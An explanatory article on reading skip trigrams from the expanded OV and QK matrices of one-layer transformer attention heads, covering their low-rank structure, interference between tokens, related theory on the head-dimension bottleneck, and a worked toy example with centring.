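# Low-rank structure of the OV and QK matrices in attention heads, and how skip trigrams are read from their largest entries

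## Tokens, attention heads and the one-layer model

A skip trigram is a pattern of three tokens in which the first can appear any distance before the other two. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and predicts, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In the skip trigram "keep … in → mind", "keep" appears earlier in the text, the current token is "in", and "mind" becomes more likely as the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, gives this example. The paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a trained neural network computes. It studies transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, and claims that one can find skip trigrams in very small transformers by inspecting their weights, the numbers learned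 in training.

Reading a skip trigram from a model's weights does not require running the model on text. Multiplying a few of the model's matrices together gives a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, in which one looks up the entries for "keep", "in" and "mind". A prompt in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) allows only this kind of weight-based analysis. It supplies the weights of a small character-level model's four blocks, permits any analysis of them, and forbids running the network or any component of it on inputs. The table has an entry for every pair of tokens, including pairs that nobody would have thought to try, whereas the more familiar method of feeding the model text and recording its output shows only how it behaves on that text.

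### From tokens to logits

A token enters the model as a one-hot vector of length n_vocab, the vocabulary size (about 50,000 here), with a 1 in the entry for that token and zeros elsewhere. The embedding matrix W_E has d_model rows and n_vocab columns. Multiplying it by a one-hot vector selects one column, the token's embedding, which has length d_model. The whole method depends on this, because any product of matrices that ends in W_E on the right has one column per token.

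The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector x_i that the model keeps at each position i of the text. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output back to it. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it. Interpretability researchers still use this picture, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) starts from it.

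The stream has no privileged basis. If we rotated it, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. The 300th coordinate of x_i therefore has no meaning of its own, and neither does a single entry of a matrix acting on x_i. In a one-hot vector, however, the 300th coordinate stands for one particular token. We therefore multiply each matrix out until its rows and columns both correspond to tokens, which produces a vocabulary-sized table whose individual entries have meaning.

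The unembedding matrix W_U, with n_vocab rows and d_model columns, turns the final residual vector into one raw score, or logit, per token. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, and raising only one logit by δ multiplies that token's odds against any other token by e^δ. Despite its name, W_U need not be the inverse of W_E, as Elhage and colleagues point out. The model has to predict the next token, and an exact inverse would return the current one.

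### One attention head, step by step

Each step so far acts on one position at a time. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions, and each layer has several in parallel. We say a head "attends" from a destination position i to source positions j as shorthand for the following computation.

1. The head multiplies x_i by a matrix W_Q to get a query q_i, and multiplies each x_j by a matrix W_K to get a key k_j. Queries and keys have length d_head, the head dimension, which is usually much smaller than d_model.
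2. The dot product of q_i and k_j is the attention score of the pair.
3. A causal mask removes every position later than i, because a model that predicts the next token must not have access to it.
4. Softmax over the remaining scores gives weights A_ij that add up to 1. All these weights together form the attention pattern A.
5. The head multiplies each x_j by a matrix W_V to get a value v_j, and adds the values up in proportion to the weights: r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j.
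6. A matrix W_O maps r_i back to length d_model, and the result goes into the residual stream at position i.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the text so far is "keep this in", and a head at "in" gives "keep" an attention score of 4, "this" a score of 1 and "in" itself a score of 0. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. If full attention to "keep" would add 3 to the logit of "mind", and attention to the other two tokens would add nothing, the head adds 0.936 × 3, or about 2.8, to that logit. The odds of "mind" against a token whose logit the head doesn't change then rise by a factor of about 17.

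In steps 1 and 2, the standard design divides each score by the square root of d_head before the softmax, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Elhage and colleagues omit this division from their equations. The divisor is the same for every pair of tokens in a head, so omitting it doesn't change the order of the scores, but calculating the actual attention weights requires it (for d_head = 64, the divisor is 8).

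Substituting the definitions of the queries, keys and values eliminates them from the equations. The score becomes x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j, and the output at position i becomes Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j. The four matrices of a head therefore act only in two pairs, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K and W_OV = W_O W_V. W_QK determines where the head attends, and W_OV determines what it moves from there. This form is meant for reading the weights; running a model in it would be, in the 2021 paper's words, "horribly inefficient". Treating heads as separate is also meant for reading the weights rather than for efficiency. Code normally stacks the r vectors of all heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix, but cutting that matrix into one block per head gives the same result as a sum of independent outputs.

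The shapes below follow Elhage and colleagues. The sizes are for a model with 12 heads of dimension 64, the usual choice in their paper, and a vocabulary rounded to 50,000.

| Matrix | Shape | Size |
|---|---|---|
| W_E | d_model × n_vocab | 768 × 50,000 |
| W_Q, W_K, W_V | d_head × d_model | 64 × 768 |
| W_O | d_model × d_head | 768 × 64 |
| W_QK, W_OV | d_model × d_model | 768 × 768 |
| A (attention pattern) | n_context × n_context | 2,048 × 2,048 |
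| W_U | n_vocab × d_model | 50,000 × 768 |

Here n_context is the maximum number of positions the model can process at once. Vectors are columns, and matrices multiply them from the left. Much of the literature uses row vectors and multiplies from the right. Ferrando and colleagues do this, so their W_OV is W_V W_O, and the source tokens in their vocabulary-sized OV table index the rows instead of the columns. Their QK table has the same orientation as the one here. Code can follow either convention, so checking which one it uses helps before looking up entries.

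### The one-layer model as a sum of paths

Elhage and colleagues start from a model with only a single layer of attention heads between the embedding and unembedding. Larger models are harder to analyze for two reasons. In a second layer, a head reads a residual stream to which earlier heads have already added material from other positions, so its input at a position no longer depends on one token alone. Ordinary transformers also alternate attention with MLP layers, which apply a nonlinear function at each position, so the matrices before and after an MLP layer cannot be multiplied together across it. Elhage and colleagues also say they had had much less success in understanding MLP layers, which they call a major weakness of their work.

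The models were small research models from 2021 with at most two layers, when GPT-3 already had 96. Most had the dimensions in the table, but one example had 32 heads of dimension 128. The equations omit biases and layer normalisation. Biases are constant terms that one can fold into the weights. Layer normalisation is a rescaling step that needs care when comparing entries.

With a single attention-only layer the logits take one line to write down. The final residual vector at position i is the embedding of the current token plus the outputs of the heads, and W_U acts on the total. Writing t_j for the one-hot vector of the token at position j, so that x_j = W_E t_j, and marking each head's matrices with h:

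```
logits_i = W_U ( W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_{j≤i} A^h_ij W_O^h W_V^h W_E t_j )
```

Multiplying out the bracket gives

```
logits_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_{j≤i} A^h_ij (W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E) t_j
```

This step is called path expansion because each term in the sum follows one route from input token to logits. A model with 12 heads has 13 terms. Heads need information about word order, but the 2021 models add it only just before W_Q and W_K, so it can change where a head attends but never enters the values. The substitution x_j = W_E t_j therefore still holds.

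The first term, W_U W_E, is the direct path, on which a token's embedding goes straight to the unembedding without passing through any head. Because this term depends only on the current token, it can represent at most bigram statistics, meaning which tokens tend to follow this one. In a model with no layers, it would be the entire model, and the best it could do would be to approximate the log-likelihood of each next token given the current one. In a model with heads, a head can also attend to the current token, and whatever it adds in that case is also a bigram effect. W_U W_E therefore represents the bigram statistics that the other terms don't capture. Elhage and colleagues report that it often seems to help with pairs that no general rule of grammar covers, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

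Each remaining term belongs to one head and contains that head's expanded OV matrix, C_OV = W_U W_O W_V W_E, which has a column for every source token and a row for every out token. The entry in column "keep" and row "mind" is the amount by which the head would raise the logit of "mind" if it gave "keep" its full attention. The attention weights come from a second matrix of the same size. Substituting x_i = W_E t_i and x_j = W_E t_j into the formula for the score gives t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E) t_j, and the bracketed matrix is the expanded QK matrix, C_QK. Its rows are destination tokens and its columns are source tokens, so the entry in row "in" and column "keep" is the score for attending from "in" back to "keep", before any contribution from position. If both entries are large, the head implements the skip trigram "keep … in → mind".

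Elhage and colleagues say that most of the mathematical observations in their 2021 paper appear in earlier work, explicitly or implicitly. They name Dong and colleagues, who had derived the same sum over paths in a study of how expressive attention networks are. Elhage and colleagues claim the use of this algebra to interpret trained models as their own contribution.

### Freezing the attention pattern

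Looking up one entry in C_QK and another in C_OV assumes that the two tables can be studied separately, even though the head uses both whenever it runs. Elhage and colleagues defend this with a thought experiment in which one runs the model on a text, records every head's attention pattern, and then runs the model again using the recorded patterns instead of recomputing them. The weights A_ij are now fixed numbers, which removes the model's only nonlinear step (the softmax inside the heads) and makes the logits a linear function of the tokens.

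Suppose "bear" replaces "keep" in the second run. If the frozen attention weight on that position is 0.936, this head's contribution to the logits changes by exactly 0.936 times the difference between the two tokens' columns of C_OV. Once the weight is fixed, the contribution does not depend on the query and key matrices or on the destination token. If "in" and "at" both give "keep" the same weight, the head adds the same amounts to the same logits in both places. Changing W_Q or W_K alters the attention weights but not C_OV.

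The separation is cleaner on the OV side than on the QK side. An entry of C_QK is a score, and the attention weight it produces also depends on the scores of all the other tokens in view, because softmax makes the weights sum to 1. The 2021 paper notes this in a footnote. Once the attention weight is fixed, the effect on the logits depends only on the source token.

*Explaining the transformer circuits framework by example*, a tutorial on the forum LessWrong, trains one-layer, one-head models to read a list of two to six integers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The OV table has a bright diagonal, which means that every number, if the head attends to it, raises its own logit most. The QK table for lists of length two made no sense until it included the position signal, which this model adds to the embedding. It then showed that larger numbers always draw more attention. So the QK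 side finds the largest number and the OV side copies it to the output, and both can be read from the tables without running the model on any lists. With a vocabulary of 64, each table has 4,096 entries and fits in one picture, whereas a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives tables of 2.5 billion entries.

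## Why the vocabulary-sized matrices have low rank

The 2.5 billion entries of an expanded OV matrix cannot all vary freely, because the head computes them from far fewer numbers. A head takes only the value vector from a source token, so with d_head = 64, its effect on the 50,000 logits depends on just 64 numbers from that token. The rank of a matrix measures this restriction. It is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a linear combination of the others. It is also the smallest inner dimension that allows the matrix to be written exactly as a product of two matrices.

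### The two factorisations

Matrix multiplication allows any bracketing of a product. The useful one cuts the chain between W_O and W_V, where the vectors are shortest:

```
C_OV = W_U W_O W_V W_E = (W_U W_O)(W_V W_E)
```

The left factor has 50,000 rows and 64 columns, and the right factor has 64 rows and 50,000 columns. On the QK side the cut falls between W_Qᵀ and W_K. Transposing a product reverses its order, so W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ equals (W_Q W_E)ᵀ and

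```
C_QK = W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E = (W_Q W_E)ᵀ (W_K W_E)
```

The rank of a matrix product AB is at most the rank of A, because each column of AB is a weighted sum of the columns of A. The left factor is W_U W_O in C_OV and (W_Q W_E)ᵀ in C_QK. Both factors have d_head = 64 columns, so C_OV and C_QK have rank at most 64, regardless of the weights or the vocabulary size.

The two factors of one table hold 2 × 50,000 × 64 = 6.4 million numbers, about 390 times fewer than the table. At four bytes per number, the factors take 26 megabytes and the table takes 10 gigabytes. A layer with 12 heads has 24 such tables, which would take 240 gigabytes in full but about 0.6 gigabytes as factors. Elhage and colleagues recommend keeping these matrices in factored form and splitting every chain of matrix products at its smallest dimension. They say the choice of algorithm often determines whether an operation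 runs slowly on a GPU or finishes instantly on a CPU.

In the factored form, the entry of the OV matrix in row c and column a is the dot product u_c · v_a, where u_c is the row of W_U W_O for out token c (its output vector) and v_a is the column of W_V W_E for source token a (its value vector). The entry for "keep" and "mind" is large if the value vector of "keep" points in roughly the same direction as the output vector of "mind" and neither vector is too short. An entry of C_QK is the dot product of the destination token's query and the source token's key. Each head therefore gives every token four 64-dimensional vectors, which are its output vector, value, query and key.

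### Why the factors themselves are unreadable

With 6.4 million numbers in place of 2.5 billion, it would be convenient to read the factors directly and skip the tables. This fails because many different pairs of factors give the same table. Take any invertible 64 × 64 matrix R and insert R and its inverse between the factors:

```
C_OV = (W_U W_O R)(R⁻¹ W_V W_E)
```

R R⁻¹ is the identity, so the product is the same as before. A model with W_O R in place of W_O and R⁻¹ W_V in place of W_V gives identical outputs on every text, although all of its value vectors have changed. On the QK side, Rᵀ W_Q and R⁻¹ W_K do the same job. (Rotary position encoding, which turns queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, narrows the choice of R for QK but not for OV.)

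R could double the first coordinate of every value vector while halving the first column of W_O, or mix all 64 coordinates. A large value in coordinate 17 of a token's value vector therefore means as little by itself as a single coordinate of the residual stream. People read the entries of the product, which don't depend on R. Since R's 4,096 entries can vary without changing the product, a rank-64 table has 6.4 million minus 4,096 degrees of freedom.

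### What the bound forbids

In a rank-64 table, any 65 columns are linearly dependent. Once 64 independent columns are fixed, the column for each of the other 49,936 source tokens must be a weighted sum of them. Training also can't generally change one entry alone, because a change to a single entry is a rank-one matrix, and adding it to the table would raise the rank to 65, which the head cannot represent.

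The identity matrix is a good test case because a head that only copied tokens would have a multiple of it as its C_OV. Attending to a token would raise that token's logit and leave the others unchanged. The squared norm of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries, which is 50,000 for the identity over a 50,000-token vocabulary. The columns of a rank-64 matrix all lie in some 64-dimensional subspace. For a given subspace, the closest such matrix to the identity is P, the matrix that projects onto that subspace, because its columns are the projections of the identity's columns. The squared length of column j of P is the diagonal entry P_jj, and the diagonal entries of a projection matrix add up to the dimension of its subspace, which is 64 here. So the best rank-64 approximation captures 64 out of 50,000, or 0.128%, of the squared norm.

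Copying heads can still work despite this, because squared norm is a stricter standard than prediction requires. Prediction depends on the differences between logits.

### What the bound allows

A matrix of rank 2 can have the largest entry of every row on the diagonal. For example, if the 50,000 tokens are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, and each token's position is both its value vector and its output vector, then the entry for two tokens is the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 for a token with itself and less than 1 for any other pair, so each token raises its own logit more than any other token's.

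The margins, however, are tiny. Neighbouring tokens are 2π/50,000 = 0.000126 radians apart, and the cosine of that angle is about 1 − 0.0000000079. Single-precision arithmetic rounds this to exactly 1, so each token would tie with its two neighbours. Giving the correct token half the probability after the softmax would require multiplying the whole table by about 100 million.

More dimensions help a lot, even when the vectors are random. Suppose every token gets a random vector of length 1 in 64 dimensions, again used on both sides. The dot product of two such vectors averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√64 = 0.125. Each row has 49,999 of these dot products off the diagonal, and the largest is usually about 0.49, compared with 1 on the diagonal. Across all 1.25 billion pairs of tokens, the largest is about 0.66, so the diagonal entry is the largest in every row by at least about 0.34.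 Multiplying the table by about 12 gives the correct token half of the probability. If every off-diagonal entry were 0, the factor would be 10.8.

| Dimensions | Arrangement of 50,000 tokens | Typical size of other entries | Largest other entry in a row | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | evenly spaced on a circle | 0.71 | 0.999999992 | 0.000000008 |
| 16 | random unit vectors | 0.25 | about 0.83 | about 0.17 |
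| 64 | random unit vectors | 0.125 | about 0.49 | about 0.51 |
| 128 | random unit vectors | 0.09 | about 0.35 | about 0.65 |

"Typical size" here is the root mean square, which equals 1/√d in each row of the table. No arrangement can do noticeably better on this measure. By the identity result, the diagonal can hold at most 0.128% of the squared norm of a rank-64 matrix with ones on its diagonal. The squares of the other entries must therefore add up to at least 39 million, an average of about 1/64 each. A better arrangement can only move the unwanted values to pairs of tokens where they do less damage.

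Copying needs one large entry per row, and similar reasoning applies to rows with several. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, studied a task in which every position names q other positions and must output the average of their vectors. They proved that one head can do this if its dimension is at least of order q log N for a text of N positions, and that the log N factor disappears with infinitely precise numbers. Their proof for infinite precision places the keys at the corners of a cyclic polytope, a shape on which large sets of corners share a face. In 64 dimensions, any 32 corners share a face, however many corners there are, and a query pointing straight out of that face gives those 32 keys the same score, higher than all the rest. As on the circle, using so few dimensions makes the margins small. Another of their constructions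 uses only 3 dimensions, with cosines of angles and a very large constant that multiplies the scores.

### Interference between tokens

A head can't raise one logit without moving others, because every entry is a dot product of vectors in a space with far fewer dimensions than there are tokens. Suppose training changes the value vector of "keep" so that full attention to it adds 3 to the logit of "mind". The smallest such change points along the output vector of "mind", and it changes every other token's logit by 3 times the cosine between that token's output vector and the one for "mind". If the output vectors were random unit vectors in 64 dimensions, a typical logit would move up or down by 0.375. About 1,100 unrelated tokens would rise by 0.75 or more, and the largest rise would be about 1.5.

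Training shapes the output vectors. It can place tokens that suit the same contexts close together, where interference is mostly harmless, and it can use other heads to cancel the rest. But some entries of the table will still be by-products of others, and these can't be identified by size alone. If both factors consisted of unrelated random unit vectors, the table would contain no learned pattern, yet with 2.5 billion entries, its largest would still reach about 0.67, more than five standard deviations above the average.

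Interference is somewhat milder on the QK side because a destination token can attend only to tokens in the text, at most 2,048 in the models of Elhage and colleagues, whereas all 50,000 out tokens compete in every prediction. Among 2,048 random unit vectors, the largest unwanted dot product is about 0.40, compared with 0.49 among 50,000.

### Maximum rank, effective rank and sums of heads

Almost any two factors with an inner size of 64 produce a table with the maximum rank of 64, so rank distinguishes very little between heads. The effective rank, the number of directions that carry most of a table's content, is more informative. A singular value decomposition writes the table as a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by strength. If the first piece has strength 10 and the other 63 have strength 1, the rank is 64, but the first piece alone holds 100/163, or 61%, of the squared norm. Interference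 also depends on the effective rank. A head that spreads its tokens over only 16 dimensions has the margins shown in the 16-dimensional row of the table above, even if its rank is 64.

Some evidence suggests that heads use few directions at a time. *Efficient Low Rank Attention for Long-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) plots the singular values of each head's queries and keys on Wikipedia text for two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and a long-context version of LLaMA-3-8B. The singular values fall off rapidly in both models. These queries and keys come from running text, so the result doesn't establish the effective rank of a table over the whole vocabulary, in which rare tokens count as much as common ones.

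In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) studied individual instances of attention. They split a head's QK matrix into rank-one pieces and the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components. They removed the most influential combinations of these pieces and outputs one at a time until the head's attention to a chosen token fell below a threshold. On three small language tasks, in models that included GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, most of the signals they found used only one rank-one piece. The head as a whole can still have a high effective rank, because it can use different pieces for different pairs of tokens.

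The bound applies to each head separately. The rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks, so if two heads attend to the same source token, their combined effect on the logits can have rank 128. Elhage and colleagues mention that models sometimes dedicate a second head to the same attention pattern. All 12 heads together can reach 12 × 64 = 768, which is also d_model. More heads could not raise the rank above 768, because all their outputs have to go through W_U. Even 768 is only 1.5% of 50,000. The sum of several heads' C_QK tables has no such meaning, since each head applies its own softmax before the outputs combine.

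One behaviour may be spread over the tables of several heads, so the large entries of one head's table may show only that head's share of the computation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) split the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into rank-one pieces, which were trained to account for the model's behaviour with as few pieces as possible on any one input. The paper treated each attention matrix in a layer as a whole, without dividing it by head, and found that the pieces typically spanned several heads.

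### Does a small head limit what a model can do?

Researchers have also studied the low rank as a possible defect in the design of transformers. In a text of n tokens, the scores between all pairs of positions form an n × n matrix, which is the product of the queries and keys, so its rank is also at most d_head. *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020) proved that if d_head is at least n and the embeddings are linearly independent, some choice of W_Q and W_K produces any desired set of positive attention weights. The proof uses the logarithms of these weights as the scores. If d_head is smaller than n, no choice works for some embeddings and attention patterns. The paper's example has one dimension and two tokens, with embeddings 1 and 0. The second token's query is 0 whatever W_Q is, so it must divide its attention equally.

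Their experiments used BERT-large, a 24-layer language model with embeddings of length 1,024. Usually d_head is d_model divided by the number of heads, so adding heads makes each one smaller. Going from 8 heads of dimension 128 to 32 heads of dimension 32 slightly lowered the score on SQuAD, a question-answering test, from 90.89 to 90.45, and accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 85.0% to 84.4%. They proposed setting the head dimension to the length of the input, regardless of the number of heads. A model built this way, with embeddings of length 512 and 32 heads of dimension 128, scored 90.95 on SQuAD and 84.9% on MNLI, with 319 million parameters against BERT-large's 336 million. Model designers have mostly not followed the proposal, which would require a great deal of computation for texts of many thousands of tokens. *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention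 Layers* (Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, 2024) found that most transformers still had heads of dimension 64 to 128, although d_model had grown from 512 in the original transformer to 8,192 in LLaMA.

That theorem covers every possible attention pattern, including dense and irregular ones that a language model may never need. Much smaller heads are enough for sparse patterns, where each position attends to just a few others. *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices* (Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller, 2021) proves that the dimension required for these patterns grows only with the logarithm of the text length L. In the proof, W_Q and W_K stay fixed and the inputs are chosen to suit the pattern. Long vectors are then compressed by random projection, which works because, as with the random vectors above, 64 dimensions have room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions. The theorem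 is more useful for its growth rate than for its constants, which are large. For one attended token per position, L = 2,048, and unwanted weights of up to half the wanted one, the formula still requires about 1,700 dimensions.

Amsel and colleagues showed that for some tasks, more heads are not an adequate substitute for larger ones, even if the total number of parameters stays the same. Their task is to return the closest of several points to a given point, with all points drawn at random from a sphere in d dimensions. A single head with d_head = d can do this to any accuracy by using the identity as its QK matrix. With heads of a smaller rank r, reaching a relative error ε takes at least on the order of (d/r)^(1/ε) heads, even with only two points to choose from. A sphere has no preferred directions, so a projection to r dimensions always discards information that matters for some inputs.

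The paper also reports training standard transformers on the opposite task, returning the farthest of 16 points in 64 dimensions. With one layer, full-rank heads learned the task, while 128 heads of rank 32 failed. The full-rank heads learned almost exactly a negative multiple of the identity, the kind of matrix that low-rank matrices approximate worst. Adding layers helped the low-rank heads, but they still did worse than the full-rank ones. In theory, two layers of rank-one heads can solve the case of two points by majority vote, since each random head is right slightly more than half the time. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that no fixed model with low-rank heads can handle every number of points.

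*Nexus* (2025) proves that computing queries and keys linearly restricts attention patterns beyond the limit on rank. Sufficiently flexible query and key functions could produce any attention pattern whose logarithm has rank up to the head dimension, but the standard linear ones fail on some patterns of rank 1. This matters less for a single head in a one-layer model, because training can adjust every token's embedding to suit that head. But twelve heads compute 12 × 3 × 64 = 2,304 query, key and value numbers from the same 768-dimensional embedding, so the embeddings can't be ideal for every head.

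*Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (Kuang, Amsel and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct attempt at a remedy. It replaces W_Qᵀ W_K with structured matrices that have high or full rank but need far fewer than d_model² parameters. The paper tests them on in-context regression, where the model sees vectors x with their values w · x for a hidden w and must predict the value for a new x. Standard transformers with eight heads failed unless d_head was nearly as large as the number of dimensions in x. With full-rank structured matrices, eight heads learned the task at a d_model of 256, whereas a standard single full-rank head needed 512.

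In the same paper they remark that language modelling does not seem to suffer from the bottleneck, though they didn't test this by varying the head size, since their main language runs all used a head dimension of 64. Earlier results from Bhojanapalli and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck starts to matter when the head dimension falls below 16, because their language models with 256-dimensional embeddings performed worse with more than 16 heads. Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings in models with a large d_model are concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the available dimensions, so projecting them to 64 dimensions probably loses less of what distinguishes one token from another than it would if they were random points on a sphere.

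## How to find and compare the largest entries

A full table for one head takes 10 gigabytes, but a program can find its largest entries while holding only a small part of it in memory. Any entry among the 100 largest in the table is also among the 100 largest in its block, so the program can compute one block at a time from the thin factors and keep only the 100 largest entries found so far.

Elhage and colleagues read skip trigrams from the largest entries by starting with a source token. They list the destination tokens with the largest entries in the source token's column of C_QK, and the out tokens with the largest entries in its column of C_OV. Any listed destination token can combine with any listed out token, so five of each give 25 skip trigrams.

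### The procedure

These steps are for one head with d_head = 64 in a one-layer attention-only model.

1. Apply the model's first layer normalisation to every column of W_E, and use the result as W_E from here on.
2. Compute the four thin factors, which are the queries W_Q W_E, the keys W_K W_E, the values W_V W_E and the output vectors W_U W_O.
3. Subtract the average key from every key, and the average output vector from every output vector.
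4. Take 1,000 source tokens at a time. Multiply all 50,000 output vectors by the values of these tokens, which gives a block of C_OV with 50 million entries. Merge the block's k largest entries into a running list of the k largest so far, then delete the block. Do the same for C_QK with the queries and keys.
5. Choose a source token, either from the running lists or by hand. Multiply its key by all the queries and its value by all the output vectors, which gives its full column in each table. Sort both columns.
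6. Pair the top destinations with the top out tokens.

Step 1 reproduces something the model does anyway, and step 3 removes quantities that softmax ignores. The costs for one head, at four bytes per number, are:

| Calculation | Multiplications | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| All four thin factors | 9.8 billion | 51 MB |
| One column of one table | 3.2 million | 0.2 MB |
| One table in blocks of 1,000 source tokens | 160 billion | 200 MB at a time |
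| One table all at once | 160 billion | 10 GB |
| One table, multiplying W_O by W_V first | 1,950 billion | 10 GB |

The last row takes 12 times as many multiplications because it uses the full 768 × 768 matrix, so each dot product has 768 terms instead of 64. At 10 trillion multiplications a second, a GPU needs 0.016 seconds for the arithmetic of one table in blocks, plus the time to search each block for its largest entries. The program can also skip many blocks. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so if the lengths of the longest value vector and the longest output vector in a block multiply to less than the smallest entry on the running list, no entry in that block can make the list.

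TransformerLens, an open-source Python library that Neel Nanda wrote for mechanistic interpretability, can carry out most of this procedure. Its FactoredMatrix class stores a large matrix as two thin factors, A and B. In the library's *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, one line of code builds the expanded OV matrices of all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small in factored form. It uses the embeddings without normalising their lengths, so the user still has to do step 1. The library also includes a one-layer attention-only model with embeddings of length 512, trained on web text and Python code, which suits the procedure better than GPT-2 does.

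Users must also write their own search for the largest entries, since TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.FactoredMatrix* lists no method for it. The page describes the full product AB as computationally demanding and heavy on GPU memory. The source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/FactoredMatrix.py* (2025) makes step 4 easy to write. Slicing rows or columns out of a factored matrix gives another factored matrix, whose product AB is just the block. The library multiplies from the right, so source tokens index the rows of its OV tables. ARENA, a training programme for AI safety engineers, uses the same library to teach induction heads, a type of head found in deeper models, according to the guide *ARENA week 4 • Intro to Mech Interp*.

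### A head small enough to check by hand

The Transformer Circuits Thread, the website that published the 2021 paper, has exercises in which readers write down the weights of attention heads. The following head, with d_head = 3 and a vocabulary of six tokens, is simple enough to write down this way. It implements two skip trigrams modelled on ones from the paper.

The first skip trigram completes a name. Tokenizers usually attach a space to the word after it, so " Ralph" is a single token. The less common form "Ralph", with no space in front, appears after an opening quotation mark, for instance, and splits into "R" and "alph". A head that attends from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" can then predict "alph". The second skip trigram comes from LaTeX, a typesetting language in which a backslash followed by "lambda" prints the Greek letter. If "lambda" has occurred before, it is a good guess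 after a backslash.

| Token | Query | Key | Value | Output vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " Ralph" | (0, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| "lambda" | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 3, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 4, 0) |
| "the" | (0, 0, 10) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| "R" | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| backslash | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| "alph" | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) |

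Suppose the text so far is " Ralph", "the", "R". The query of "R" gives " Ralph" a score of 2 × 3 = 6, and gives "the" and "R" itself a score of 0. Softmax turns these scores into weights of e⁶/(e⁶ + 2) = 0.995 for " Ralph" and about 0.0025 for each of the others. The value of " Ralph" times the output vector of "alph" is 4, so the head adds 0.995 × 4 = 3.98 to the logit of "alph". (This omits the usual division of scores by √d_head. With it, the weight would be 0.94 and the head would add 3.76.)

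The largest entries in the tables give " Ralph … the → alph" as this head's strongest skip trigram, rather than the expected " Ralph … R → alph". The column for " Ralph" in C_OV has one nonzero entry, the 4 for "alph", so the out token is clear. In C_QK, the largest entry in the column for " Ralph" is the 10 for "the", ahead of the 6 for "R". Every entry in the row for "the" is 10, so the six largest entries in C_QK all come from that row.

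### Centring the tables

Those tens have no effect on the model. Adding a constant c to every score in a row multiplies each exponential in the softmax, and their total, by e^c, which cancels. A row of tens therefore produces the same attention as a row of zeros. In the text " Ralph", "the", the head at "the" divides its attention equally and adds 2 to "alph" whether its row contains tens or zeros.

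Since only differences within a row matter, we can subtract each row's average over the source tokens without changing the model's behaviour. In the example, the arrows show the effect of this centring:

| Destination | Source " Ralph" | Source "lambda" | Each other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "R" | 6 → 5 | 0 → −1 | 0 → −1 |
| backslash | 0 → −1 | 6 → 5 | 0 → −1 |
| "the" | 10 → 0 | 10 → 0 | 10 → 0 |
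| " Ralph", "lambda" or "alph" | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

The top destination for " Ralph" is now "R", which gives " Ralph … R → alph".

Logits also matter only through their differences, so we can subtract each C_OV column's average over the out tokens from the entries in that column. In the example, the entry for " Ralph" and "alph" goes from 4 to 3.33, and the other entries in that column go from 0 to −0.67.

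We can centre both tables without writing them out. The average of a row of C_QK is the average of the dot products of one query with all the keys, which equals the dot product of that query with the average key. Subtracting the average key from every key therefore centres every row at once. In symbols, with n tokens in the vocabulary, a column **1** of n ones, and P = I − **1 1**ᵀ/n,

```
C_QK P = (W_Q W_E)ᵀ (W_K W_E P)
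P C_OV = (P W_U W_O) (W_V W_E)
```

On the right, P acts only on a thin factor. The inner dimension stays at 64, so centring can't raise the rank, although it can lower it. In the example, the average key is (0.5, 0.5, 1). Subtracting it makes the third coordinate of every key 0, and the rank of C_QK falls from 3 to 2. That third coordinate acted like a key bias, a constant vector that many models add to every key. A key bias adds the same amount to every entry in a row, so centring removes it too. A query bias adds a different amount to each source's score and changes where the head attends, so it should be added to the queries before step 4.

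Centring doesn't change the order within a row of C_QK or within a column of C_OV. For a fixed source, the out tokens therefore keep their order, but the destinations can change order, as "the" and "R" did. Comparing different source tokens requires centring C_OV, because otherwise a source that raises every logit would look important.

A plain average gives a rare token as much influence as "the". Weighting the average key by token frequency is just as valid, since it still subtracts the same vector from every key. The centred entries then compare each source with a typical token of running text. If " Ralph" and "lambda" were very rare, the average key in the example would be close to (0, 0, 1), and the entry for "R" and " Ralph" would stay close to 6.

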